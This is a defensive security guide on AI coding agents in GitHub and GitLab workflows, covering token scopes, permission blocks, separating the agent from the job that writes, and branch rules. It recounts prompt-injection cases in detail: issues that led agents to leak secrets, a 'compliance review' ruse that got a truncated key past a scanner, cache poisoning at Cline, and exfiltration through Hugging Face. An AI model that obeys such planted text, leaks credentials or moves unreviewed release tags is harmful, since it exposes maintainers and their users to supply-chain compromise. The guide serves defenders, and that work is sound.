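A classic personal access token is the worst choice, because it covers every repository its owner can access, including those of any organisation she works for. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* strongly recommends setting an expiry date. GitHub removes tokens left unused for a year, but this doesn't help with an agent that uses its token every night.

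Some teams create a separate GitHub account for their automation and use its token, so that the token reaches only the repositories they have added the account to. This works if they keep that list short. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, teams can't limit such an account to read-only access on a repository owned by a person rather than an organisation.

Each deploy key covers one repository and is read-only unless someone grants it write access. But a key with write access can do what an organisation member with admin access can do, and it keeps working after the person who created it leaves the project or someone uninstalls the app that created it. GitHub recommends using an app instead.

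An app token lasts an hour and can be limited to a single repository and specific permissions. However, the workflow needs the app's private key to request a token, and teams usually store that key as a secret. An attacker who steals the key can keep requesting tokens for every repository where the app is installed, so the one-hour limit no longer helps. The tidetable maintainers should therefore install the app only on the repositories it needs, and request the token in a step that finishes before the agent starts.

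The column on workflow files matters because an agent that could edit these files could give later runs more permissions. GitHub's list of job-token permissions has no entry for workflow files, so a maintainer can't grant a job token the right to edit them, even by mistake. But the agent can still change the scripts that a workflow runs. The Miasma worm, for example, altered a project's test script.

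GitLab's equivalent is the CI/CD job token, which also expires when the job ends. By default it can't push. A project can let it push to the project's own repository, but those pushes don't start a pipeline. The token has the same access as the user who started the job, so an agent can do more when a maintainer starts it than when a contributor with fewer rights does.

### When an agent's push starts another workflow

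If tidetable's fixing agent pushes a commit with the job token, the tests that normally run on every push don't run. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that events caused by the job token generally don't start a new workflow run, so that a workflow can't keep triggering itself by accident.

This rule also slows the spread of a planted file. If an agent copies the file to another branch, the push doesn't start the agent that works there, but that agent will load the file on its next scheduled run or when a person pushes to the branch.

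The rule has two exceptions. The first is for dispatch events, which a program sends to start a workflow and which always work. A job token with a commit right can send one of the two kinds, repository_dispatch. A compromised agent could therefore start any workflow in its repository that listens for that event, so the maintainers should check what those workflows can do.

The other exception covers pull requests. When a workflow opens, updates or reopens a pull request with the job token, GitHub prepares the usual runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. GitHub introduced this on 11 June (*Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026). Before that, the runs didn't happen, and people sometimes merged automated pull requests without noticing that they hadn't been tested. GitHub Enterprise Server 3.20, which companies host themselves, has only the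 dispatch exception.

Teams that wanted tests to run on their agent's changes had a reason to replace the job token. GitHub's documentation suggests an app token or a personal access token for this, and with either one, the runs start without approval. But either token also lets one agent's push start the next agent, and a classic personal access token lets the agent write to all of the token owner's repositories.

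Since June, a team whose agent opens pull requests can go back to the job token and have a maintainer approve the runs by hand, with one click for each update. The maintainer should look at the changed scripts before approving, because the run will execute them. A team that wants tests to run without approval still needs another credential, and the narrowest that works is an app token for that one repository.

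### What the permission settings allow

A workflow file can include a permissions block that lists what the job token may do. Five settings matter most for an agent.

| Setting | What write access allows |
|---|---|
| contents | Committing to branches, merging pull requests and publishing releases |
| pull-requests | Opening, labelling and reviewing pull requests |
| issues | Labelling, closing and editing issues, including other people's |
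| workflows | Changing workflow files (app tokens and personal access tokens only) |
| id-token | Requesting an identity token, which another service may exchange for a credential |

If a workflow has a permissions block, GitHub denies access to everything the block doesn't mention, except basic information about the repository, so even a two-line block strictly limits the token. Without a block, the token's default permissions may include the right to commit. Maintainers can also set permissions for each job, so a triage job doesn't have to share the rights of a release job in the same file.

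The permissions block restricts only the job token. If the workflow also gives the agent a personal access token, the agent can do whatever that token allows, even if the block grants only read access. A maintainer reviewing a workflow has to check both the block and every secret the workflow passes to the agent.

The pull-requests setting is connected to an organisation setting outside the workflow file, a single switch that allows workflows to create and approve pull requests (GitHub, 2022). If tidetable's maintainers turn it on so that their fixing agent can open pull requests, workflows can also approve pull requests opened by others. An agent's approval should therefore not count towards the reviews that main requires.

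The `id-token: write` setting lets a job ask GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which workflow is running and where. Despite its name, it doesn't let the job change anything in the repository. A cloud provider, for instance, can accept the token and issue a temporary credential, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent one. The provider can restrict this exchange to certain branches or environments. The access an agent gets through this setting depends on what the other service grants, which the workflow file doesn't show.

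### Workflows that run on strangers' pull requests

GitHub has two main triggers for pull requests, and they protect the project in different ways. The ordinary one, pull_request, uses the workflow file from the pull request itself, which a stranger may have changed. To limit the risk, GitHub gives runs from forks a read-only token and none of the project's other secrets.

With the other trigger, pull_request_target, the workflow file comes from the project's default branch, so the stranger can't change it. GitHub therefore gives the job the project's secrets and, if the workflow asks for it, a token with write access. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, this is safe until the workflow fetches the stranger's files and runs something from them, such as a test script. That code then runs with access to the project's secrets.

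This mistake is easier to make with an agent. GitHub tells maintainers to make sure a workflow only inspects the fetched files as data. In an ordinary workflow, a maintainer can check this by reading the commands. But an agent that loads a CLAUDE.md from those files treats that file as instructions rather than data, even though no step has run the stranger's code.

GitHub has tightened pull_request_target three times within a year:

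- Since 8 December 2025, the workflow file always comes from the default branch. Before that, an attacker could aim a pull request at an old branch whose workflow still contained a flaw that the maintainers had fixed on main, as GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains.
- Since 18 June 2026, the newest version of the checkout step refuses to fetch a fork's pull request under this trigger unless the workflow explicitly allows it. GitHub (2026) announced that older supported versions would do the same from 16 July.
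- A default policy will block the trigger in public repositories that have no policy of their own. At present GitHub only records which runs it would have blocked. It plans to start enforcing the policy on 2 December 2026.

If a project chose this trigger so that its agent could review strangers' pull requests, the agent will stop running in December unless the maintainers add a policy that allows it. They could also consider whether the agent needs the secrets.

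The change to the checkout step doesn't cover every workflow. A workflow that pins the step to a commit hash doesn't receive the update automatically, although pinning is otherwise the safer practice. The step also can't stop a workflow that fetches the files with a different command, or one that a comment triggers.

The checkout change and the read-only token for forks do not apply to pull requests from branches inside the repository, so they do little against copies that an agent has pushed to those branches.

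### The token that the checkout step leaves behind

By default, the checkout step saves its credential on the runner's disk so that later steps can fetch and push. According to the README for GitHub's step, *Action for checking out a repo*, older versions put the credential in the repository's git settings, while version 6 and later put it in a separate file in the runner's temporary folder. The step deletes the credential when the job ends, so it is still on disk while the agent runs.

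The new location prevents some accidents, such as a workflow that uploads the whole working folder with the token inside. An agent that can read the temporary folder can still read the token. In one of the GitInject attacks, the agent searched the files in that folder.

The saved credential can also grant more access than the job token. A workflow that needs a second private repository has to give the checkout step another credential, often a personal access token, and the step saves that credential too. tidetable's maintainers might think they had given harbourmap's token only to the checkout step, while the agent could read it from disk.

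Setting `persist-credentials` to `false` prevents this. An agent that only reads or comments can still do its work. If a job has to push, the maintainers can give the token directly to the step that pushes, which runs after the agent has finished.

### From a public issue to write access

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw that could have let a stranger who opened an issue take over a repository that used Anthropic's Claude Code Action. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026 and published the details on 1 June.

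The action was supposed to start only for people with write access, but its check let through every GitHub App on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed it. That assumption was wrong because anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on any public repository without being installed there. The action had a second check for human users in one of its two modes, but not in the mode that runs a fixed prompt from the workflow file.

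Once the agent had started, the attack took three steps.

1. The issue contained text that looked like an error message. The agent tried to recover from the supposed error, and in doing so it read the secrets in its own environment and wrote them into the issue.
2. These secrets included the credentials that the job used to request an identity token. With them, the attacker could request one too.
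3. Anthropic's server accepted the identity token and returned an app token for the repository. By default, that token could write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

A maintainer would not have learned this from the workflow file. Anthropic's default workflow gave the job token only read access to the repository's contents, but it also set `id-token` to `write`. That setting amounted to a commit right because it let the job get an app token with write access from Anthropic's server. The action needed the setting by default, since it used the app token unless the maintainers supplied another.

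The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have used the flaw there to change the action's code. Any project that used the action without pinning it to a commit hash could then have run the changed version.

RyotaK also found a slower route in Anthropic's example triage workflow, which many projects had copied. The workflow let anyone start the agent, and the agent published a summary of its work that anyone could read. An attacker could trick the agent into putting its job token in the summary. That token could only edit issues, but a maintainer might then ask Claude, in a different workflow, to work on an issue. If the attacker edited that issue before Claude read it, the attacker's text would reach an agent that could get the app token. The attacker would have had to act quickly, because the job token expires when the job ends.

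This second route shows that permission to edit issues is riskier than it looks. In a repository with several agents, issues are also input for the other agents, so a token that can edit issues can be used to change what a more powerful agent reads.

Anthropic fixed the faulty check on 16 January, four days after the report, by requiring a human user in both modes. Over the following months it turned off the public summary by default, removed secrets from the environment of commands the agent runs, and made the action ignore text edited after the agent started. All the fixes are in version 1.0.94. Anthropic rated the flaws' severity 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS v4.0 scale, a common standard, and paid RyotaK $4,800.

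RyotaK tested the takeover only in private experiments, and The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used it on a real target. But on 17 February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the repository of Cline, a coding agent. An instruction injected into an issue title led to the theft of an npm publishing token, which the attackers used to release a version of Cline that installed another AI agent on users' machines. That version stayed available for about eight hours. The attackers didn't need commit rights, because the token let them publish directly to Cline's users.

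RyotaK still recommends against letting people without write access start the Claude action, even if the action has few permissions. By the time of publication, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. That is a good reason not to rely on the agent software to protect a valuable secret on the runner.

### What the file-reading tool could reach

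In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the agent's file-reading tool that had remained after some of these repairs. The tool could still reach the model provider's key because it runs inside the main Claude Code process, and on Linux a process can read its own environment as a file.

Microsoft's researchers tested this in a laboratory workflow with the protection for shell commands switched on. Their injected text presented the task as a compliance review and asked the model to leave off the start of the key. This overcame the model's tendency to withhold credentials, and GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for known key formats, didn't recognise the shortened key.

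Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool no longer opens some sensitive system files. This change alone doesn't protect a token that the checkout step has saved elsewhere on the disk, so maintainers should still turn off token saving in that step.

The agent has to pay for its model, so the provider's key is hard to remove from the job completely. Microsoft advises giving each workflow its own key and watching for unusual use, such as traffic from a new address. If one of tidetable's keys leaks, the maintainers can then tell which workflow it came from and cancel that key without stopping the other workflows.

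### How the credential changes the spread number

In the spread formula, R = e × s × N × c, the credential determines N, the number of other repositories that the agent can write to. The table uses the earlier example's values for the other terms (e = 0.5, s = 0.2 and c = 0.9). It also shows R for an auto-run file, where s is 1 because the file runs without a model having to follow instructions.

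| Agent's credential | N | R with s = 0.2 | R with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal access token that reaches 40 other repositories | 40 | 3.6 | 18 |
| App token that reaches four | 4 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Job token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the personal access token with the app token brings R well below 1, so a planted file would affect about 1.6 repositories on average before it stopped spreading. With these values, R stays below 1 as long as the credential reaches no more than 11 other repositories.

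But that threshold depends on how often agents obey, which an attacker can increase. With an auto-run file, even the app token gives an R above 1. The spread would still stop at five repositories if all their agents used the same app, because those agents couldn't write anywhere else. If one of the five also had a token for other projects, the file could spread to those projects. The maintainers should therefore also check the credentials of the agents in the repositories that their own agent can write to.

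With the job token, N is zero only if the agent can't obtain any other credential. A saved personal access token raises N again, and an identity token can also raise it if another service exchanges that token for a credential with broader access.

Passive spread happens whichever credential the agent has. In the earlier example, it carried the file from each affected repository to another 0.6 on average. With passive spread included, the average is 0.6 for the job token, for a total of 2.5 affected repositories, and 0.96 for the app token, for a total of 25. The difference between the two narrow credentials is therefore much larger than it first appeared.

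In the flaw that RyotaK found, for example, the stolen app token covered only the repository it was issued for, so N was zero. But malicious code in the action's own repository could have spread through ordinary updates to every project that used the action.

### Permission blocks for two agents

tidetable's triage agent reads source files and labels issues, so it needs two permissions.

```yaml
permissions:
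  contents: read
  issues: write
```

If the agent doesn't need the source files, the maintainers can remove the first line and the checkout step. The block leaves out id-token, so the job can't request an identity token. Maintainers who use the Claude Code Action therefore have to pass it the job token explicitly, because otherwise it will try to obtain its app token.

The fixing agent also needs to read the logs of failed tests, commit its changes to a branch and open a pull request.

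```yaml
permissions:
  actions: read
  contents: write
  pull-requests: write
```

The organisation's setting that lets workflows create pull requests must also be on. The permissions block can't limit the agent to one branch, because "contents: write" covers every branch in the repository. The agent can commit directly to main unless tidetable has a rule that protects that branch. The maintainers can also move both write permissions to a separate job, so that the agent's job has only read access.

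## Separating the agent from the job that writes

If tidetable's maintainers move the write permissions to a separate job, the agent never holds a credential that can commit. The agent edits its own copy of the files and outputs a record of the proposed change. The separate job runs an ordinary script, with no model, that checks the record against fixed rules and commits the change if it passes. A stranger's text can still mislead the agent, but the script will still apply every rule.

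GitHub's Agentic Workflows separate the agent from the job that writes, and GitHub calls the agent's requests "safe outputs". GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives four reasons for this design: least privilege, protection against prompt injection, a record of what the agent asked for, and a limit on each kind of operation.

### From the agent's request to a commit

A change to tidetable would pass through these stages:

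1. The agent runs in a container with a read-only token. It can edit files and make commits in its local copy, but it can't push them.
2. To propose a change, the agent calls a tool for creating a pull request. The tool doesn't contact GitHub. A small server next to the agent checks that the request has the right form and adds it to a file.
3. When the agent has finished, the workflow redacts its output and runs a detection step on it, as GitHub shows in a diagram of the system.
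4. GitHub's storage for workflow files carries the requests to the second job, along with a patch, which is a file recording exactly which lines the agent changed.
5. The second job checks the request and the patch, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, prohibits the agent's job from having any write permission or access to the write credentials while it runs. Requests must go through the storage service, which keeps a log and makes tampering easier to detect, and not through environment variables, a network connection or a shared folder.

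The second job normally uses the job token, with only the permissions its task requires. A job that opens issues can write to issues and nothing else. If the maintainers want tidetable's agent to update harbourmap as well, they must name harbourmap in the settings and give the second job a token that covers it. In the spread formula, N then depends on the maintainers' list of repositories, because the agent can't write to any.

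The second job applies the patch but doesn't run the code in it. If a maintainer added a step there to run the tests before opening the pull request, the agent's code would run in the job that holds the write credential, which the separation is meant to prevent.

### What the second job checks

The table shows the defaults for new pull requests as of late May 2026, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

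| Check | Default | What the maintainers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per run | 1 | The number |
| Target branch | Set by the workflow | They can list other branches the agent may choose |
| Files in the patch | At most 100 | The number |
| Size of the patch | At most 1,024 KB | The size |
| Allowed paths | Any file that isn't protected | They can list the only paths the agent may touch |
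| Protected files | The job refuses the whole patch | They can send the decision to a person, exempt some files or switch the check off |
| Draft status | Always a draft | They can switch it off, but the agent can't |

The protected files include instruction files, package manifests (which list a project's dependencies), and everything in a top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. That covers most of the places where a planted file would work. The Miasma worm's auto-run files belong in those dot folders, so the second job would reject a patch that contained them. But Miasma appears to have pushed its files with a stolen token, and such a push bypasses the second job.

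README.md and CONTRIBUTING.md are also protected, because agents often import them as context. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about instruction files. One list has AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md protected in every workflow, while a more detailed one adds only the files used by the workflow's own agent. If the second list is right, a workflow that runs Copilot could let through a new CLAUDE.md, which a Claude agent in the same repository would then load.

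A list of allowed paths avoids this uncertainty. The second job rejects any patch that includes a file outside those paths, so the maintainers don't have to predict which files a future agent will treat as instructions. The two checks are independent, and a patch has to pass both.

The limit on pull requests slows the spread but doesn't stop it. Suppose the second job can write to 40 repositories and the planted text is in a file that passes the other checks. With the limit, an agent that obeys the text can open one pull request per run instead of 40. If the text stays in place for ten runs and the agent obeys it one time in five, the agent opens two pull requests on average, and R is 2 if people merge both.

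### A documentation agent that edits a workflow file

Suppose tidetable adds an agent that keeps the pages in its docs folder up to date. The maintainers choose tighter limits than the defaults.

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    base-branch: main
    max: 1
    max-patch-files: 10
    max-patch-size: 100
    allowed-files:
      - docs/**
```

A stranger files an issue that correctly reports a wrong time zone on the page about harbours. A hidden paragraph in the issue tells the agent to also change the workflow that runs the tests. The agent obeys, and its patch changes both docs/harbours.md and .github/workflows/tests.yml.

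The patch changes two files, totals a few kilobytes and would open one pull request against the right branch, all within the second job's limits. But the workflow file doesn't match docs/**, so the job rejects the patch. The file would also fail the other path check, which protects everything under .github/. Even if the maintainers had relaxed both checks by mistake, GitHub would reject the push, because a job token can't change workflow files.

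Nothing reaches the repository, not even the correction to the time zone. The second job also cancels the agent's other pending requests, such as a comment on the issue. The maintainers have to fix the page themselves, but they learn from the failure that something tried to change their tests. They could have set the system to drop files under .github/ from every patch. The correction would then have gone through, but the attempt would have been much easier to miss.

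If the hidden paragraph had asked for a change to a test script in an ordinary folder, the list of allowed paths would have caught it, but the list of protected files would not.

### How GitHub's cloud coding agent compares

GitHub also offers a ready-made coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which works on a task in GitHub's environment and opens a pull request. Its limits depend more on branches and people than on file paths.

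As of April 2026, the agent could push only to a new branch whose name starts with "copilot/" or, if somebody mentioned it on an existing pull request, to that pull request's branch. The agent can't run git push itself and has to use a restricted push operation. It also can't push to the default branch, according to GitHub's advice to companies. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training page from June, adds that the agent can't access any repository except the one it is working in. N is therefore zero unless a workflow that runs on its changes has a wider credential.

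The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, so a person has to do both. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that this person can't be the one who asked for the change. Otherwise, someone with write access could have the agent write code and get it merged without anyone else's involvement.

GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor and doesn't run workflows on its changes until a person clicks a button to approve the workflows. This delays test results, so in March 2026 GitHub let administrators turn off the approval step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In August, GitHub still warned in its documentation that doing so could let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository.

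According to the same documentation, people should look carefully for changes to workflow files before they approve a run. So the cloud agent's pull request can include a change like the one to tests.yml, which the second job in Agentic Workflows refuses, and a tired maintainer may approve the run anyway.

### Harmful changes that pass the checks

A path check doesn't detect harmful changes to files the agent is allowed to edit. If tidetable's agent follows an instruction in the stranger's hidden paragraph to add a malicious script to docs/harbours.md, the patch passes every check in the table. Microsoft recorded an attempt of this kind on a copy of a documentation project. The second job cleans the titles and text of issues, comments and pull requests, but not the contents of the patch. An agent that fixes failing tests is even harder to restrict because it has to be able to change source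 code.

GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is wrong for the situation, and it recommends monitoring and periodic review. Maintainers can also run a workflow in a preview mode, which shows the agent's intended actions without carrying them out.

Planted text can also get into docs/harbours.md. The path check still helps, because an agent that later opens the page reads the text as part of a document, and models in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues obeyed documents less readily than instruction files. This advantage disappears if tidetable's CLAUDE.md tells agents to load a page from docs as guidance. The maintainers should check for such references before letting an agent edit the folder.

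An agent without write access can still leak what it reads. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026), a security company's monthly roundup, lists a case in which GitHub Agentic Workflows read private repositories and posted the contents in a public comment. The roundup gives few details, but these workflows are ordinarily allowed to post comments. An agent whose comments are public should therefore have read access only to public material.

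### Cline and the shared build cache

The agent's job can also influence a more powerful job without sending it a request. Cline, whose npm token attackers used in February, had a workflow with this problem from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* describes how a stranger could have used an issue title to reach the tokens that published Cline to its users.

The workflow started a triage agent for every new issue, whoever had filed it. The agent could run any shell command, and its prompt included the issue's title. A maintainer who checked only the credentials would have found little to worry about, because the job token had restricted permissions and the only other secret was the key to the model provider. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every attempt, although attacks on that model rarely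 succeeded in the public competition described earlier.

Once an attacker's code was running on the triage job's machine, it could reach the build cache, where workflows keep downloaded dependencies so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. According to Khan, any workflow on the default branch can write to that branch's cache, even if its file contains nothing about caching. A workflow can't overwrite an existing entry, but it can fill the cache until GitHub removes the old entries, and then save altered ones under the same names. Since November 2025, GitHub has removed entries as soon as the cache exceeds 10 GB. Before that, it removed them once a day, which made the attack much slower.

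Cline's nightly release job took its dependencies from the same cache and held the tokens for publishing to npm and two editor extension marketplaces. Cline required a maintainer's approval for full releases, but the nightly tokens could publish those too, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline. Within hours of his public disclosure on 9 February, the company removed the agent's workflow and stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs. It also tried to replace its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish the unauthorised version.

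The thief probably got the token through the triage agent. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that someone had tampered with the cache, but he only presumes that the attacker got in through an issue. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

A separate writing job alone would not have prevented this, because the attack didn't require the triage agent to have commit rights and the altered dependencies would not have appeared in any patch. Either removing the agent's shell or having the release job download its dependencies afresh would have blocked the route that Khan describes.

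### A leftover file in OpenAI's workflow

Elad Meged of Novee Security found a smaller version of the same problem in a workflow that OpenAI used to detect duplicate issues. He presented it at Black Hat in August 2026, along with flaws in Anthropic's and Google's agents.

*Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, describes how the workflow ran Codex twice in one job. The first run read a stranger's issue and classified it. A script then checked the classification, and a second run, which had a GitHub token, applied the label. But both runs used the same working folder. An attacker could get the first run to leave an AGENTS.md there, and the second run would load it as the project's instructions. The script wouldn't catch the file because it checked only the first run's answer.

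OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate checkouts, made the sandbox read-only and protected AGENTS.md from changes. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, but that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. Novee found more than 100 public repositories with configurations resembling those in its three case studies, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

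The two cases differ in how long the attacker's material has to survive. In OpenAI's workflow, it lasted only until the next step of the same job. In Cline's, it could stay in the cache until the nightly release at about 2 a.m., long after GitHub had deleted the machine that ran the agent.

### Closing the routes between runs

Each agent run should have its own job, because two runs in one job share a folder even on GitHub's machines, as they did at OpenAI. Each job should also start on a clean machine, as jobs on GitHub's own runners do. If tidetable's maintainers use their own machine, they need to wipe or replace it between jobs, because a file left by the triage agent could otherwise reach the fixing agent. Anything that must pass from one run to the next should go in a file with a fixed format, and the second job should check that file as strictly as it would check text from a stranger.

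Release jobs should not restore anything from a cache that an agent's job can write to. Khan argues that the integrity of a release is worth a few extra minutes of build time. He also advises projects to publish nightly versions under a separate package name and account, so that a token stolen from the nightly job can't publish a full release.

An agent may need to remember things between runs, such as which issues it has already seen. GitHub's specification sorts runs into four levels of trust and gives each level its own branch for stored data. This is meant to stop a run that has read a stranger's issue from leaving data for a run that handles only merged code. These branches hold only the agents' memory, so maintainers still have to keep ordinary dependency caches away from release jobs.

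Restricting the network makes it harder for an agent to send out what it has read. GitHub's first defence against leaked secrets in Agentic Workflows was to have the agent's container reach the internet through a firewall and its model through a proxy. But a firewall has to allow some addresses, and an attacker may be able to use one of them. Novee got secrets out of a Claude Code workflow by encoding them in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish. A firewall also may not stop an agent from fetching an attacker's code. In Khan's test, the malicious package came from a fork on GitHub, which many coding agents need to reach.

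Limits inside the agent software can also fail. In Novee's test, Gemini CLI didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had configured.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged recommends tracing everything an agent produces or can influence to any later stage with different privileges. For tidetable's triage agent, this would include labels, comments, edited issues, stored files and cache entries. If adding a label starts the fixing agent, a stranger who can influence the triage agent can decide when the fixing agent runs and which issue it reads.

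## Reviewing and merging the agent's changes

When the second job opens a pull request, the agent's change is still on a side branch of tidetable. Forks, clones and releases mostly take their files from main, so a planted file can spread much further after somebody merges it. On GitHub, maintainers can set rules about who may change main and what review a change needs first. These rules also cover commits that bypass the second job, such as those pushed with a stolen token.

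### Rules for the main branch

GitHub has two systems for such rules. A branch protection rule covers one branch, or every branch whose name matches a pattern, and only one rule can apply to a branch at a time. A ruleset can also cover tags, and several rulesets can apply at once. Both are free for public repositories.

Five settings matter most against a planted file:

- Require a pull request and at least one approval. In a ruleset these are separate settings. If the maintainers require only a pull request, an agent with a commit right could open one and merge it itself.
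- Block force pushes. A force push replaces a branch's history instead of adding to it, so it can point main at commits that nobody approved.
- Dismiss approvals when the proposed changes are no longer the ones the reviewer saw. Otherwise, an agent could add a planted file to a pull request that a maintainer had already approved.
- Require somebody other than the last person to push to approve the latest push.
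- Require approval from code owners, the people or teams a project names as responsible for particular files.

GitHub blocks force pushes by default in both systems, but maintainers have to turn on the other four settings. The third and fourth overlap. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the fourth as a compromise for complex pull requests, because earlier approvals stay valid. The page recommends dismissing old approvals if maintainers are worried about unapproved content in an approved pull request.

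Tags need rules too, because dependent projects often fetch a release by its tag. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow that gave Claude the logs of failed tests and told it to carry out any deployment steps mentioned there. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, a planted error message listing such a step led Claude to move a release tag to a commit that nobody had reviewed. The workflow never started from an outsider's fork, so the researchers left the attack out of their results. But an agent that can push branches to the repository has access that an outsider lacks. A ruleset that lets only listed people update tags would stop this attack.

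### Administrators, apps and bypass lists

The two systems treat administrators differently by default.

| Who pushes | Branch protection rule | Ruleset |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator | Exempt, unless the maintainers also apply the rule to administrators | Bound, unless on the bypass list |
| An app with admin permissions | Can push even if the rule limits who may push | Bound, unless on the bypass list |
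| Any other app | Bound | Bound, unless on the bypass list |

The ruleset entry for administrators is partly inferred. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* says that administrators can't rename a default branch that a ruleset protects from force pushes unless they have permission to bypass the ruleset.

The rules on main apply to an agent that uses a job token, because the token counts as an ordinary app. But a branch protection rule exempts administrators by default. If main has only a default branch protection rule and a tidetable maintainer gives the agent her personal access token, the agent shares her exemption and can push a planted file straight to main. The maintainers should either use a ruleset or apply the branch protection rule to administrators too.

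Bypass lists can undo all of this. With the standard kind of bypass, someone has to choose to override the rules, and GitHub records it prominently. In September 2025, GitHub added a second kind for trusted automation such as migration bots, called an exemption, which "silently skips enforcement" (GitHub, *New ruleset bypass type*, 2025). If tidetable's agent used an exempt app, it could commit to main without review, and nobody would get the usual signal.

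Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to add individual users and service accounts to a repository's bypass list. GitHub (2026) presents this as a way to avoid creating a team for one account, but it also makes it easier to exempt a bot. tidetable's list should be empty, or contain one person with the standard bypass for emergencies. It should not include any account whose credentials an agent can reach.

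### Sorting changes by path

A reviewer can't give every line the same attention. A planted change can affect an agent or a runner mostly through a few kinds of file, so those files need a named owner.

| Kind of file | Examples | What a bad change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow files | .github/workflows/ | Give later runs more permissions or secrets |
| Instruction files | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, GEMINI.md, REVIEW.md, .cursor/ | Direct every agent that loads them |
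| Auto-run files | .claude/, .gemini/, .vscode/, .mcp.json | Start a program without asking the model |
| Build and test scripts | scripts/, tests/, package.json | Run code on the runner or a developer's machine |
| Dependency lists | package.json, package-lock.json | Bring in somebody else's code |
| The owners file | .github/CODEOWNERS | Change who has to approve everything else |

Any page that an instruction file tells agents to load belongs on the list too.

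On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns the owners. Suppose tidetable is a JavaScript project and now has a few contributors with write access besides its two maintainers. All of them belong to a team called committers, and the maintainers also have their own team.

```
# Any committer can approve ordinary changes.
*                    @tidetable/committers

# A maintainer must approve changes to these.
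/.github/            @tidetable/maintainers
CLAUDE.md            @tidetable/maintainers
AGENTS.md            @tidetable/maintainers
GEMINI.md            @tidetable/maintainers
REVIEW.md            @tidetable/maintainers
.mcp.json            @tidetable/maintainers
.claude/             @tidetable/maintainers
.gemini/             @tidetable/maintainers
.cursor/             @tidetable/maintainers
.vscode/             @tidetable/maintainers
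/scripts/            @tidetable/maintainers
/tests/              @tidetable/maintainers
package.json         @tidetable/maintainers
package-lock.json    @tidetable/maintainers
```

On its own, the CODEOWNERS file only makes GitHub request a review from the owners. To require their approval, the maintainers have to turn on the code owner setting for main. GitHub reads the file from the branch the pull request would merge into, so a stranger can't become an owner by editing the file in their own pull request.

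GitHub's *About code owners* describes several ways in which the file can fail to do what its authors meant:

- The last matching line wins. If somebody adds a line at the end that gives all .md files to the committers, CLAUDE.md no longer needs a maintainer.
- GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and assigns no owner if the named team lacks write access.
- Patterns are case-sensitive. A file called claude.md would match only the first line, yet a tool on a Mac that looks for CLAUDE.md may well open it.
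- GitHub doesn't automatically ask owners to review a draft. GitHub Agentic Workflows opens drafts by default, so the owners may hear about a change only when somebody marks it as ready.

Approval from one owner is enough, even if the line names several. An organisation that wants two people to read each workflow change can use a separate rule, described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), that requires a set number of approvals from a team for changes to certain paths. tidetable shouldn't require two approvals from a team of two, because neither maintainer could then merge her own changes to those files.

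Private and internal repositories on GitHub's Team plan can use a push ruleset, a stronger option that can reject any push that touches listed paths, on every branch and in every fork. An organisation could use one to keep new copies of CLAUDE.md off side branches as well as main.

With the rules in place, a maintainer can review an agent's pull request in this order:

1. Look at the list of changed files before reading the agent's description or any AI review.
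2. If a file from the table is on the list, ask whether the task required it. An agent that updates documentation has no reason to edit a test script. If the change is unexplained, leave it unmerged and look for the text that led to it.
3. If the task did require it, have the file's owner read the source text instead of the rendered page, which hides HTML comments. She should look for instructions to copy files, commit elsewhere, skip a check or load another page.
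4. Check each new dependency by name, and check that the lockfile contains no changes that the dependency list doesn't explain.
5. Review the remaining files as usual, and approve only the latest version.

The person who started the agent shouldn't be the only reviewer of its changes. The rules on main check who pushed a change but not who requested it. When a workflow opens a pull request with the job token, the author is a bot, so the maintainer who started the run can approve it alone. GitHub prevents this for its Copilot cloud agent, but tidetable's maintainers would have to agree among themselves not to do it.

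### What a signed commit proves

Both systems can also require signed commits. A valid signature shows that the signer had a particular key and that nobody has altered the commit since. This is better evidence than the author field, which attackers in the Miasma and Hades campaigns filled in as they liked.

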